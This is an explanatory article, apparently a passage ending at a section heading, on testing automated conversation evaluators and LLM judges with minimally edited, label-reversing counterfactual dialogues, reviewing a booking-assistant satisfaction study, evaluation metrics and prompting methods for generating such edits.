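# Testing automated evaluators of conversations with label-flipped examples written by language models

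## What a label-flipped conversation is and what it tests

Label-flip testing checks automated evaluators, which are systems that assign labels or scores to conversations. Developers rely on evaluators because people can read only a fraction of what a chat system produces. A tester takes a conversation with a known label, has a language model edit it slightly so that the correct label reverses, and checks whether the evaluator's verdict reverses too.

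User satisfaction classifiers are a common kind of automated evaluator. They are usually small models trained on conversations that people have rated. In *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, Khalid and Lee (2022) tested one built on BERT, an early language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The classifier gives each conversation between a customer and a booking assistant a score from 1 to 5.

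An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to act as an evaluator, often with a *rubric*, which is one or more written criteria to apply. In the medical benchmark HealthBench, clinicians wrote separate rubrics for each conversation, and a judge decides whether a chatbot's reply meets them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with a rubric that requires the correct starting dose of a blood-pressure drug.

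A safety judge is an LLM judge whose rubric concerns harm. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Judge Reliability Harness*. On the benchmark HarmBench, the judge decides whether a single reply violates a safety policy. On AgentHarm, it assesses an *agent transcript*, the record of a model working through a task over many messages, often with tool calls.

The evaluator is supposed to output a conversation's *quality label*, the verdict (such as satisfied or dissatisfied) that the conversation should receive under a stated criterion.

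### Why agreement with human labels can mislead

The usual check compares an evaluator's verdicts with human labels on a sample of ordinary conversations. Most of these conversations go well, which distorts the result. In *CAUSE*, Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024) counted the labels in two standard collections of task dialogues. MultiWOZ has 11,816 satisfied labels and 737 dissatisfied ones, and SGD has 13,059 and 774. A program that labeled every MultiWOZ item "satisfied" would agree with the annotators 94% of the time and find none of the dissatisfied users.

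Real evaluators can behave much like that program. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 language models check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of these judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time while accepting three quarters of the invalid feedback. The judges were checking code feedback rather than conversations, but the same arithmetic applies wherever failures are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) describes heavily imbalanced test sets as common in safety evaluation.

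Replacing raw agreement with a better statistic helps only in part. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired chatbot replies. Raw agreement of 85% corresponded to about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Repeating the run is not a safeguard either, because two of the judges gave almost identical verdicts each time and still favoured a reply for its position in the pair. Kappa can also fall towards zero when one class is rare, even for an evaluator that handles that class well, and no statistic can make up for a sample with hardly any bad conversations.

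The skew is milder with a modern chatbot, but detecting dissatisfaction is hard. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which the users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a reply. The best detector of these messages scored 33.2% on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8%, and GPT-5.1 reached 26.1% at most. Averages like these show that the detectors miss a good deal, but not which features of a conversation affect their verdicts. To find that out, a tester has to change one feature and keep the rest the same.

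### Reversing the label with a small edit

A *label-flipped counterfactual* is an edited copy of a conversation, changed as little as possible, whose correct quality label is the opposite of the original's. Suppose a user asks a booking assistant to reserve the Maple Lodge for two nights from Friday, and the assistant answers once. Abolghasemi and colleagues give written definitions that can settle the label. The user counts as satisfied if the system understands the request and meets it fully or partly, or explains how the user can get it met. The user counts as dissatisfied if the system fails to understand or fulfil the request. Here is how those definitions apply to four versions of the answer:

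| The assistant's answer | Kind of text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "I have booked the Maple Lodge for two nights from Friday." | Original | Satisfied |
| "I could not book the Maple Lodge for two nights from Friday." | Label-flipped counterfactual | Dissatisfied |
| "All done: you have a room at the Maple Lodge from Friday, for two nights." | Label-preserving edit | Satisfied |
| "I have booked the Maple Lodge for one night from Friday." | Failed attempt at a flip | Satisfied, because the answer meets part of the request |

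The refusal has the same length, tone, hotel and dates as the original. If an evaluator rates both answers satisfactory, its rating does not depend on whether the user got the room. A *label-preserving edit* is a change, such as a paraphrase or a new layout, that should leave the quality label unchanged.

The *generator* is the language model that writes the edited conversation, and the *intended label* is the label the tester told it to produce. A generator asked for a dissatisfied user might well shorten the stay, as in the one-night booking. But the written definition counts a partly met request as satisfied, so an evaluator that keeps its verdict is correct, and a careless tester would record an error. Many people would call a guest who got half a stay dissatisfied, which is a good reason to fix the criterion before editing any conversations. The *flip success rate* is the share of generated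 edits whose correct label actually reverses. *Label noise* means test items whose recorded label is wrong or whose correct label nobody can settle.

### The other kind of counterfactual

In machine learning the word "counterfactual" more often refers to a way of explaining a model. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, define it as the answer to a search problem. A trained model *f* assigns the text *x* to one class, and the search looks for the nearest text *c* that the model assigns to a different class, *y′*:

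minimise dist(*x*, *c*) subject to *f*(*c*) = *y′*

A label-flip test judges an edit by whether it changes the correct label, rather than by the model's own output. If *y\**(*x*) is the correct label of *x*, the edited example *c* must satisfy *y\**(*c*) ≠ *y\**(*x*), a condition that does not involve the model *f*. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) stresses this difference because counterfactuals written as extra training data must also flip the correct label.

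If deleting "from Friday" from the original answer changed a classifier's verdict to dissatisfied, the edit would help explain the classifier by showing that its verdict depends on those two words. But it would not be a label-flipped counterfactual, because the guest still has the room and the correct label is still satisfied. Explanatory counterfactuals reverse the verdict by construction, so an evaluator tested on them would score 100% however bad it was. The test needs edits that change the correct label. Nothing inside the evaluator can confirm that an edit has done so, so a person or another model has to decide.

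### Sensitivity and invariance

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a valid evaluator, a pairing they credit to earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues on testing language models. *Invariance* means that the verdict stays the same when an edit preserves the correct label, and *sensitivity* means that the verdict changes when an edit changes the correct label. Whether an edit changes the correct label depends on the criterion, not on the size of the edit. Making the register more formal doesn't change the label if the criterion is accuracy, but it may if the criterion is tone. Changing two words can reverse a label even when rewriting a whole paragraph would not.

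Invariance, *S*, is the share of label-preserving pairs on which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity, *R*, is the share of label-changing pairs on which it changes. The *verdict reversal rate* is a slightly stricter form of *R* that counts only changes in the intended direction. An evaluator that answers "satisfied" to everything has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Neither applies the criterion, yet each gets a perfect score on one measure and an average of 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of the two values is possible, so a good result on one implies nothing about the other.

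Khalid and Lee found the first of these failures in a BERT satisfaction classifier, which gave almost every conversation the same score, damaged or not. It failed on 97% of replies that contradicted the conversation but on only 4% of harmless paraphrases, so it would look very robust if judged on the paraphrases alone. They attribute the uniform scores to the lopsided ratings in its training data. A coherence metric built on GPT-2, which they tested on everyday dialogues, tended towards the opposite failure. It correctly marked down all the clumsy paraphrases, but its score also changed on 87% of the natural ones.

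LLM judges tend towards the first failure. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on scientific claims, and three human annotators decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict. The judges averaged an *S* of 0.945 and an *R* of 0.319. Changing the format changed 2.9% of verdicts, while removing a hedge, which made the claim stronger than its evidence, changed only 21%.

For conversations, Bagaria and colleagues had one model write a reply that satisfied a HealthBench rubric and another that violated it. The judge correctly marked the first as satisfying the rubric and the second as violating it in 37.7% of 493 pairs. This figure calls for caution because the judge, with 7 billion parameters, and the model that wrote the replies were both small, and some of the failures may come from ambiguous rubrics or badly made pairs. Still, a separate classifier that received only the rubric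 predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance, which suggests that the rubric's wording partly explains them.

Label-preserving edits can go wrong too. In a first batch by Chen and colleagues, the generator padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known". These phrases looked like filler but added claims that were not in the evidence. Annotators judged that about two thirds of the padded sentences claimed either more or less than the originals.

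### From hand-written revisions to prompted ones

People wrote the first label-flipped examples, which were used with ordinary text classifiers. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One classifier trained on the original reviews was 79.3% accurate on originals but only 55.7% accurate on revised ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training it on both sets raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%, so the revisions could improve a classifier as well as reveal its weakness. Each revision took a worker about five minutes and cost $0.65, plus the cost of checking.

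In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to do similar work on ten datasets. A contrast set is a group of small variations on one test example that usually change its label. Model performance dropped by as much as 25% on these sets, and a thousand examples took about one person-week to produce. They advised against automating the work, arguing that a method for changing a text so that its correct label changes mostly presupposes a model that can already do the task.

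Khalid and Lee next tested dialogue evaluators, using rules instead of experts to edit the conversations. Some rules negated verbs, swapped names, or replaced a reply with a random or dull one. Others made edits that should not change the score. Both kinds of test therefore existed for dialogue evaluators by 2022, although Chen and colleagues present sensitivity as a property that research on judges had not measured. In a manual check of 250 of the edited conversations, the rules had worked 84% of the time.

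In December 2023, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues applied 14 kinds of damage to replies and whole dialogues, and tested whether seven language models acting as evaluators would lower their scores by more than a set margin. PaLM-2 Bison did best on single replies, succeeding in 40% of cases on average, and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B did best on whole dialogues, with 39%. No model was robust to every kind of damage. Those models are now long out of date. Also, all the edits lowered quality, so an evaluator that simply marked down any altered text would have done very well.

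A language model prompted to write the edits can take the whole conversation, the written criterion and the target label, and return a fluent reply that fits the earlier turns. It can also try to turn a bad conversation into a good one by supplying the answer it lacked, which no rule for shuffling turns or negating verbs can do. Gardner and colleagues' objection still applies, which is that if a language model could reverse labels without error, one might as well use it as the evaluator. Generating is easier than evaluating, since the generator starts from a known label and can choose which fact to break, but any mistake it makes becomes an error in the answer key.

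### The procedure

The tester writes down the criterion and the meaning of each label, then draws a sample of conversations with trusted labels. For each conversation, the generator makes as few changes as possible to produce a version that should earn the opposite label. It also produces a label-preserving edit for comparison. A *verifier*, a model that checks whether an edit achieved its intended label, screens the edits, and people accept, correct or discard those that remain. The flip success rate comes from people's decisions on the edits as they were before screening, or on a sample of them. The evaluator then scores originals and edits under identical settings, with no sign of which is which. The tester computes the verdict reversal rate on the label-flipped pairs and the share of label-preserving pairs on which the verdict held, then reads through the failures for a fixable pattern.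 Dev and colleagues have released open-source software that automates much of this sequence, with human review as an optional step.

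## A complete example: reversing satisfaction labels in booking dialogues

In 2024 Abolghasemi and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on conversations with booking assistants. GPT-4 rewrote 1,775 of the assistants' replies, people checked whether each rewrite had reversed the user's satisfaction, and four evaluators then labeled the originals and the confirmed rewrites. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those used, so the scores don't show what evaluators can do now. Abolghasemi's 2026 thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, reprints the study as a chapter with the same models and results. The study is still a good example because its published figures are detailed enough to work out how many replies of each kind an evaluator got right. Those counts support only part of the 2024 paper's conclusion.

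### From five ratings to two labels

The conversations and their original labels come from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*. They collected ratings for 1,000 dialogues from MultiWOZ and 1,000 from SGD, in which users look for hotels, trains, restaurants and the like. At least three annotators rated the user's satisfaction at each turn, on a scale from 1 to 5. Abolghasemi and colleagues merged the five ratings into two labels:

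| Rating | What the assistant did | MultiWOZ | SGD | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither understood nor fulfilled the request | 12 | 5 | Dissatisfied |
| 2 | Understood the request but did not satisfy it in any way | 725 | 769 | Dissatisfied |
| 3 | Satisfied part of the request, or explained how to get it fulfilled | 11,141 | 11,515 | Satisfied |
| 4 | Satisfied the request, but with extra turns or unrequested information | 669 | 1,494 | Satisfied |
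| 5 | Satisfied the request completely and efficiently | 6 | 50 | Satisfied |

Two labels leave annotators less room for personal interpretation, and they suit a developer who only wants to find the conversations that went wrong. Ratings of 2 and 3 make up 95% of the MultiWOZ ratings and 89% of the SGD ones, so the label usually depends on the distinction between those two, which is whether the reply gave the user at least part of what they asked for. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.574 across the whole collection, which includes three other sets of dialogues.

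Low ratings are rare even though Sun and colleagues kept only conversations in which a classifier detected a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness. How rare depends partly on how the annotators' ratings are combined. In *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) averaged the ratings for practically the same turns and counted any average below 3 as dissatisfied. By that rule, 27.4% of the MultiWOZ turns and 22.2% of the SGD turns are dissatisfied, against 6.4% and 6.8% under the labels that Abolghasemi and colleagues used. The likely reason is that a single low rating can pull the average below 3 without changing the majority rating. If two annotators give a 3 and one gives a 2, the average of 2.67 counts as dissatisfied, but the majority rating of 3 counts as satisfied. The labels of at least 15% of the turns therefore depend on how the ratings are combined, and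 it is hard to say what "reversing" such a label would involve.

### Replacing only the last reply

A dialogue with *T* turns is a sequence of user messages *U* and assistant replies *R*:

*D* = {(*U*₁, *R*₁), …, (*U*ₜ, *R*ₜ)}, with *t* = *T*

The evaluator reads *D* and predicts the user's satisfaction after the last reply. The generator writes a new last reply, *R̂*ₜ, and leaves everything before it alone:

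*D̂* = {(*U*₁, *R*₁), …, (*U*ₜ, *R̂*ₜ)}

A test item can stop at any of the assistant's replies, so one dialogue can supply several items.

The annotators rated satisfaction after the assistant's reply and before the user's next message. An evaluator working at the same point cannot see whether the user goes on to complain or say thank you. That makes its task harder, but a live system could use the verdict to change course before the user gives up. The timing also keeps the edits small. If each conversation included the user's next message, turning a booking into a refusal would leave the user thanking the assistant for refusing, and the generator would have to rewrite that message too.

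Later work confirms that dissatisfaction is hard to detect at this point. When Saito and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 only the assistant's reply, it scored at most 20.3%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. It did better when given only the user's next message. A small BERT model trained for the task scored almost as well from the reply (32.0%) as from the message (33.1%), so the reply contains some evidence. The labels in that study came from the users themselves, whereas the MultiWOZ and SGD labels came from outside readers and record whether a reply appeared to meet the request. That is easier to reverse on purpose than a user's private opinion.

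The prompt first gives GPT-4 the role of a "counterfactual utterance generator". If the assistant's last reply failed to understand or fulfil the request, GPT-4 should write one that does both, and vice versa. Two worked examples follow, which makes this a *few-shot* prompt. One replaces an apology that the assistant's restaurant system is down with a recommendation for a Chinese restaurant called the Golden Dragon. The other replaces confirmation that a station has bike parking with a reply that the assistant has no information about parking. The dialogue to edit comes last.

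This prompt omits any instruction to make the smallest possible change, the rule that a partly met request counts as satisfied, and the recorded label. Without the label, GPT-4 has to judge whether the last reply fulfilled the request and then write a reply with the opposite outcome. If its judgment differs from the recorded label, the new reply will deserve the label the conversation already had.

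In one of the published edits, a user asks whether the Acorn guest house has any restrictions on young children. The original assistant answers that children are welcome. GPT-4 changes little except this reply. In its version, the assistant is not sure about the policy and offers to find a guest house more suitable for families, which leaves the user's question unanswered.

An edit in the opposite direction, from dissatisfied to satisfied, is less clean. A user wants to book the Hamilton Lodge for six people, for two nights from Wednesday. The original assistant reports that the booking failed and asks whether another day or length of stay would work. GPT-4's version confirms the booking and repeats all the details. It has 29 words to the original's 15 and a much warmer tone, so an evaluator could tell the two apart without noticing that the booking succeeded. The original label of dissatisfied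 is also debatable, because offering to try another day might count as explaining how to get the request fulfilled, which would earn a 3.

### How many edits reversed the label

Two annotators labeled each rewritten dialogue as satisfied or dissatisfied, and a third settled disagreements. They followed the guidelines of Sun and colleagues, but used two labels instead of five ratings. Abolghasemi and colleagues mixed real dialogues in with the generated ones so that the annotators could not learn to expect a particular answer. Cohen's kappa between the first two annotators was 0.84 on MultiWOZ and 0.86 on SGD. The annotators also judged whether each new reply fitted the conversation, to catch cases such as an assistant answering a hotel request with a restaurant reservation. They agreed on 97.6% of these judgements for MultiWOZ and 95.2% for SGD.

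Both kappas are well above the 0.574 for the original ratings, but the statistics are not strictly comparable, and two labels are easier to agree on than five. The failures GPT-4 wrote may also have been more obvious than the real ones. Agreement shows that the annotators applied the guidelines in the same way, but they could have made the same mistakes.

The originals were the test portion of a split published by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who had divided the data 8:1:1 for training, validation and testing. The flip success rates were as follows:

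| Direction of the edit | MultiWOZ | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied to dissatisfied | 524 of 811 (64.6%) | 731 of 848 (86.2%) |
| Dissatisfied to satisfied | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 76 (14.5%) |
| Both directions | 543 of 851 (63.8%) | 742 of 924 (80.3%) |

Abolghasemi and colleagues kept only the edits that human annotators had confirmed. Without this check, more than a third of the MultiWOZ answer key would have been wrong.

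They infer from comparing the two directions that GPT-4 is better at writing unsatisfactory replies than satisfactory ones. That is plausible, since an assistant can fail a request in many ways but can fulfil it only by covering what the user has asked for over several turns. The size of the gap on MultiWOZ is uncertain, because 19 successes out of 40 give a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 63%. The gap on SGD is far too large to be due to chance. But the Hamilton Lodge edit shows that inventing a confirmed booking is not difficult, so the success rate of 14.5% needs some other explanation.

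Errors in the recorded labels could also explain unsuccessful edits. Suppose an annotator in 2021 marked a good reply as dissatisfied. GPT-4 is not given that label, so it treats the reply as satisfactory and rewrites it as one that fails the user. The new annotators correctly label the rewritten reply dissatisfied, which matches the recorded label, so the edit counts as unsuccessful. Such errors affect a larger share of the rarer label. If annotators had wrongly marked just 3% of some 850 satisfactory SGD turns as dissatisfied, about 25 of the 76 dissatisfied labels would be wrong. The new annotators' labels for the real dialogues in their pool would help to separate the two explanations, but Abolghasemi and colleagues do not report them.

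A newer generator with a more specific instruction can do better, at least at making good text bad, though success also depends on the criterion. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had Gemini 3 Flash spoil chatbot answers with minimal changes in one of four specified ways, such as swapping a key name or reversing a condition. They checked 96 of the results by hand. Of the answers to difficult questions about software, mathematics and logic, 92.2% were invalid as intended, compared with 59.4% for creative writing, presumably because a story can still be good with a different name in it.

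### The scores, and what a constant answer would score

Two of the four evaluators, BERT and ASAP, were classifiers trained on the original dialogues, where 6% to 7% of the labels were "dissatisfied". ASAP, from *Modeling User Satisfaction Dynamics in Dialogue via Hawkes Process* (2023), adds a component that tracks how satisfaction changes from turn to turn. The other two, Zephyr and Mistral, were open language models with 7 billion parameters each. They received no special training, only a prompt that defined the two labels and included one example of each.

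Abolghasemi and colleagues tested all four on the original replies, on the flipped set of confirmed edits, and on the two combined. The last two rows of this table give the accuracy of a program that always returns the same answer:

| Evaluator | MultiWOZ original | MultiWOZ flipped | MultiWOZ mixed | SGD original | SGD flipped | SGD mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.30% | 3.50% | 59.54% | 91.34% | 2.83% | 51.92% |
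| ASAP | 94.95% | 4.24% | 59.61% | 92.10% | 4.99% | 53.30% |
| Zephyr | 73.80% | 88.95% | 79.70% | 84.63% | 83.69% | 84.21% |
| Mistral | 80.14% | 82.32% | 80.99% | 87.01% | 73.72% | 81.09% |
| Always "satisfied" | 95.30% | 3.50% | 59.54% | 91.77% | 1.48% | 51.56% |
| Always "dissatisfied" | 4.70% | 96.50% | 40.46% | 8.23% | 98.52% | 48.44% |

The paper concludes that the two language models identify dissatisfaction more robustly than the classifiers, whose high scores on the original data depend on there being few dissatisfied users in it.

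On MultiWOZ, BERT's three accuracies are exactly those of a program that always answers "satisfied". Such a program gets 811 of the 851 originals right (95.30%), 19 of the 543 flipped replies (3.50%) and 830 of the 1,394 in the mixed set (59.54%). Repeating the dissatisfied training examples ten or twenty times, a technique called up-sampling, helped only a little. BERT's best results on the flipped sets were 12.3% on MultiWOZ and 21.4% on SGD.

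High accuracy on the flipped sets alone does not show that an evaluator can recognise dissatisfaction. So few edits turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one that a program that always answers "dissatisfied" gets 524 of the 543 flipped MultiWOZ replies right, or 96.5%. The language models Zephyr and Mistral scored lower, at 88.95% and 82.32%.

The mixed set is a better test, and both language models do much better on it than they would by always giving the same answer. But the label can almost always be predicted from who wrote the reply, which is a flaw. Of the 830 satisfied replies in the MultiWOZ set, 811 are originals, and GPT-4 wrote 524 of the 564 dissatisfied ones. A program that could only recognise GPT-4's writing, and labeled those replies dissatisfied and the rest satisfied, would get 811 + 524 = 1,335 of the 1,394 replies right, or 95.8%, far better than any of the four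 evaluators. Recognising the writing might not be hard, since people playing the assistant typed the original MultiWOZ replies, sometimes with spelling mistakes.

### Scoring the pairs with the Jaccard index

Abolghasemi and colleagues also compared the evaluators on conversations that share the same history and differ only in the last reply. They used the Jaccard index:

*J* = |*M* ∩ *C*| / |*M* ∪ *C*|

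Here *M* is the set of conversations whose original version the evaluator labels correctly, and *C* is the set whose edited version it labels correctly. The index divides the number of conversations it labels correctly in both versions by the number it labels correctly in at least one. On MultiWOZ, Zephyr scored 0.73 and Mistral 0.63, while the best settings of BERT and ASAP scored 0.04 and 0.02. The ranking was the same on SGD, with scores of 0.75, 0.66, 0.16 and 0.05.

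The index has an advantage over accuracy, because an evaluator that always gives the same answer is right about exactly one version of each conversation and so scores 0. The index does not solve the problem of origin, though, because a program that recognised GPT-4's writing would be right about both versions nearly every time. The index also ignores conversations that the evaluator gets wrong twice. The definition of *M* seems to include even originals for which no edit succeeded. If so, a perfect evaluator would score only 543/851 = 0.64 on MultiWOZ, which is lower than Zephyr's score.

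### Real failures and generated ones

The counts behind the percentages are more revealing than either measure. Besides accuracy, the study reports the average of two recalls, which are the shares of satisfied and of dissatisfied replies that an evaluator labels correctly. Together the two figures fix the counts. Zephyr's accuracy on the MultiWOZ originals was 73.80%, which is 628 correct answers out of 851, and its average recall was 56.54%. The only combination that fits is 613 of the 811 satisfied replies and 15 of the 40 dissatisfied ones. The same calculation works for the other evaluators:

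| Evaluator (no up-sampling) | Original dissatisfied replies found, of 40 | Generated dissatisfied replies found, of 524 | Original satisfied replies wrongly flagged, of 811 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASAP | 19 | 14 | 22 |
| Zephyr | 15 | 465 | 198 |
| Mistral | 12 | 429 | 141 |

On the original data, ASAP looked like the best evaluator. It found more of the dissatisfied replies than either language model, with a small fraction of their false alarms. But its verdicts hardly depended on the last reply. It flagged 2.7% of the satisfied originals, and 2.7% of the satisfied replies that GPT-4 had turned into failures. It also flagged 19 of the 40 dissatisfied originals and 10 of the 19 replies that GPT-4 had repaired. It most likely relied on the earlier turns, which GPT-4 left unchanged. This weakness did not show in the results on the original test set, and exposing it is the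 label-flip test's most convincing result here.

The language models' verdicts did depend on the last reply. Zephyr flagged 465 of the 524 generated failures. Even if all 198 of its false alarms were on the originals of those conversations, its verdict changed from satisfied to dissatisfied in at least 267 pairs, or 51%. For Mistral the minimum is 288 pairs, or 55%. ASAP's verdict changed this way in at most 14 pairs.

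The language models caught most of the generated failures but missed most of the real ones. On MultiWOZ, Zephyr caught 89% of the generated dissatisfied replies but 38% of the real ones, and Mistral caught 82% and 30%. The gap was wider on SGD, at 83% against 14% for Zephyr and 73% against 13% for Mistral. When Zephyr called a real MultiWOZ user dissatisfied, the recorded label agreed only 15 times out of 213, so a developer using it to find bad conversations would have read about 13 good ones for each bad one. GPT-4's failures may have been more blatant than the real ones, with an explicit "sorry" or "I'm not sure" where a real assistant had misunderstood something. Errors in the original labels, or the models' reaction to GPT-4's style, may also explain some of the difference.

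These counts also affect how to interpret another experiment in the study. Abolghasemi and colleagues added generated dissatisfied replies to the originals in steps of five percentage points, and the classifiers' scores dropped sharply as the proportion of dissatisfied replies rose. They describe this as a test of robustness to label balance. But adding dissatisfied replies changes an evaluator's recall, the share of them it finds, only if the new replies differ in kind from the originals. ASAP found 48% of the real dissatisfied replies and under 3% of the generated ones, so its recall had to fall as generated replies made up more of the total.

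Results on real conversations suggest the same thing. With the averaged ratings of Kim and colleagues, about a quarter of the turns are labelled dissatisfied, and none of the text is generated. ASAP still scored higher than GPT-4 when GPT-4 had three examples in its prompt, with 56.6% against 45.8% on MultiWOZ and 64.4% against 52.8% on SGD. This task had three labels instead of two. ASAP had the advantage of training on the more balanced labels, which fits Abolghasemi and colleagues' suggestion that better-balanced training data would make such classifiers more robust.

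A current LLM judge may also miss some edits of this kind. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of revised answers in which one revision had corrected a planted error and the other had not. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 80.9% of 574 pairs when a weaker model had written the revisions, but in only 54.6% of 205 pairs when a stronger model had written them.

Edits that keep the label unchanged would have answered many of the questions the booking study leaves open. GPT-4 could have paraphrased the satisfactory replies without changing what the user received. If Zephyr had still labeled them satisfied, its score would probably not be a reaction to GPT-4's style. GPT-4 could also have written replies that apologise for a delay and then confirm the booking, to test whether the word "sorry" was enough to make an evaluator choose the dissatisfied label. More replies changed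 from dissatisfied to satisfied are needed too, because 19 on MultiWOZ and 11 on SGD are too few to show whether an evaluator notices that a problem has been fixed. Abolghasemi and colleagues point out that all their dialogues are in English, and that reversing a user's satisfaction with a whole dialogue, rather than with one reply, would take a more elaborate generation method.

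## Writing the instruction that produces a small, label-reversing edit

The booking study's instruction to GPT-4 did not specify what counted as a failed request, how much of the reply to change or how to word the result. Specifying these points makes the edits easier to check and harder to recognize by their style.

### What to decide before writing the prompt

The instruction starts with the criterion, which has to define both labels. "Write a reply that would leave the customer dissatisfied" defines neither, because customers differ in what they tolerate. A usable definition assigns specific borderline cases, such as a partial refund, to one label or the other. It should also list the features that don't affect the label. Otherwise, a generator told to make a reply worse may make it slower or ruder without changing the label.

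The instruction needs to give the generator both the recorded label and the target label, which set the direction of the edit. If the generator cannot find anything in the reply that would justify the recorded label, that label may be wrong, and a person should look at the conversation. A test set also needs similar numbers of edits in each direction, which takes some planning because bad originals are scarce.

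The tester then picks the reply to edit, which should be the one the label depends on. In most support conversations, this is the reply where the assistant grants or refuses the request. If an earlier message mentions the same fact, changing only one mention creates a contradiction. An evaluator may then mark the conversation down for that without noticing the missing refund.

Length and tone should stay the same, unlike in the Hamilton Lodge edit, so that an evaluator cannot pass by giving higher scores to long, friendly answers. For the same reason, the instruction should forbid phrases that announce the flaw, such as "unfortunately", "I'm not sure" or a new apology. Real assistants often fail while sounding confident, and an evaluator that relies on apologies will miss those failures.

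Later messages can reveal the edit if they respond to the original reply. The simplest remedy is to end both versions of the conversation at the edited reply, as in the booking study. If the criterion depends on what happens after that reply, the generator has to rewrite the later responses too, and each rewritten message makes the edit larger. In a long agent transcript, one changed message can conflict with dozens of later ones.

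### Measuring the size of an edit

Testers usually measure the size of an edit with *normalized edit distance*. The Levenshtein distance lev(*x*, *c*) between an original *x* and an edit *c* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text puts the result between 0 (identical) and 1 (nothing in common):

*d*(*x*, *c*) = lev(*x*, *c*) / max(|*x*|, |*c*|)

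Edit distance can be measured in characters or words. Words are easier to count by hand. Turning "I have booked the Maple Lodge for two nights from Friday" into "I could not book the Maple Lodge for two nights from Friday" takes two replacements and one insertion. Dividing these three edits by the 12 words in the longer sentence gives a distance of 0.25.

Some studies also report semantic similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. Neither measure can show whether the label changed.

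### One instruction, or several steps

The simplest method is a single instruction, usually with a few worked examples. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *PNEG*, measured how much the examples help when GPT-3 writes irrelevant replies to a conversation. They used those replies as wrong answers to train a model that picks the right reply out of six. On a test set of deliberately confusing replies, the model chose correctly 84.1% of the time if GPT-3 had seen no examples, 89.3% with one and 92.8% with two. GPT-3 also tended to write longer replies when the example replies were longer, with a correlation of 0.38 for a single example. A tester should therefore choose examples that are themselves small edits of unchanged length, and include label flips in both directions.

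FIZLE works without examples. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, describe a one-step and a two-step version. In the one-step version, the model receives a text, its current label and a target label, and makes minimal changes to get from one label to the other. The two-step version works like this:

1. The model lists the words in the text that led to the current label, and nothing else.
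2. The same model rewrites the text by changing as few of those words as possible, so that the label becomes the target label.

The list restricts where the model can edit. Across seven models and three datasets, the two-step version made smaller edits in 20 of the 21 combinations, but it changed the label less often in 17 of them.

An earlier method by the same group, introduced in *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) and called FLARE in later papers, adds a first step in which the model names the abstract features behind the label, such as "tone" or "ambiguity in text". The model then lists the words associated with those features and edits a minimal set of them. For a reply about a refund, the feature might be "the money goes back to the customer" and the words "refunded" and "$30". Naming the feature first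 could help when the label depends on how two statements relate rather than on any single word. In one published example, a family enjoys the waves at the beach in one sentence and is out at a restaurant in the next, and GPT-4 named "location discrepancy" as a feature.

Both papers include results on film reviews, where the label is positive or negative:

| Method | GPT-3.5: labels changed | GPT-3.5: edit distance | GPT-4: labels changed | GPT-4: edit distance |
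|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one step | 59.2% | 0.24 | 99.6% | 0.23 |
| FIZLE, two steps | 78.5% | 0.13 | 97.2% | 0.14 |
| FLARE, three steps | 86.4% | 0.44 | 98.0% | 0.42 |

The extra steps raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 27 percentage points. GPT-4 almost always succeeded with one step, so for a stronger model the main benefit of listing the words is a smaller edit. FLARE's edits were about three times as large as two-step FIZLE's, perhaps because FLARE's last prompt allows the meaning of the text to change and omits the target label.

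In these papers, "labels changed" means that a small trained classifier gave the edited text a different label. The classifier makes mistakes, so the figures only roughly show how often the correct label changed. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues used FIZLE to test classifiers rather than explain them, they kept to label-preserving edits because nobody had checked whether the other edits really reversed the label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues had 90 people label edits made with FIZLE and FLARE. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), which the paper attributes partly to edits that had not fully moved the text to the new label or that readers could take either way.

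### Trying again after a failure

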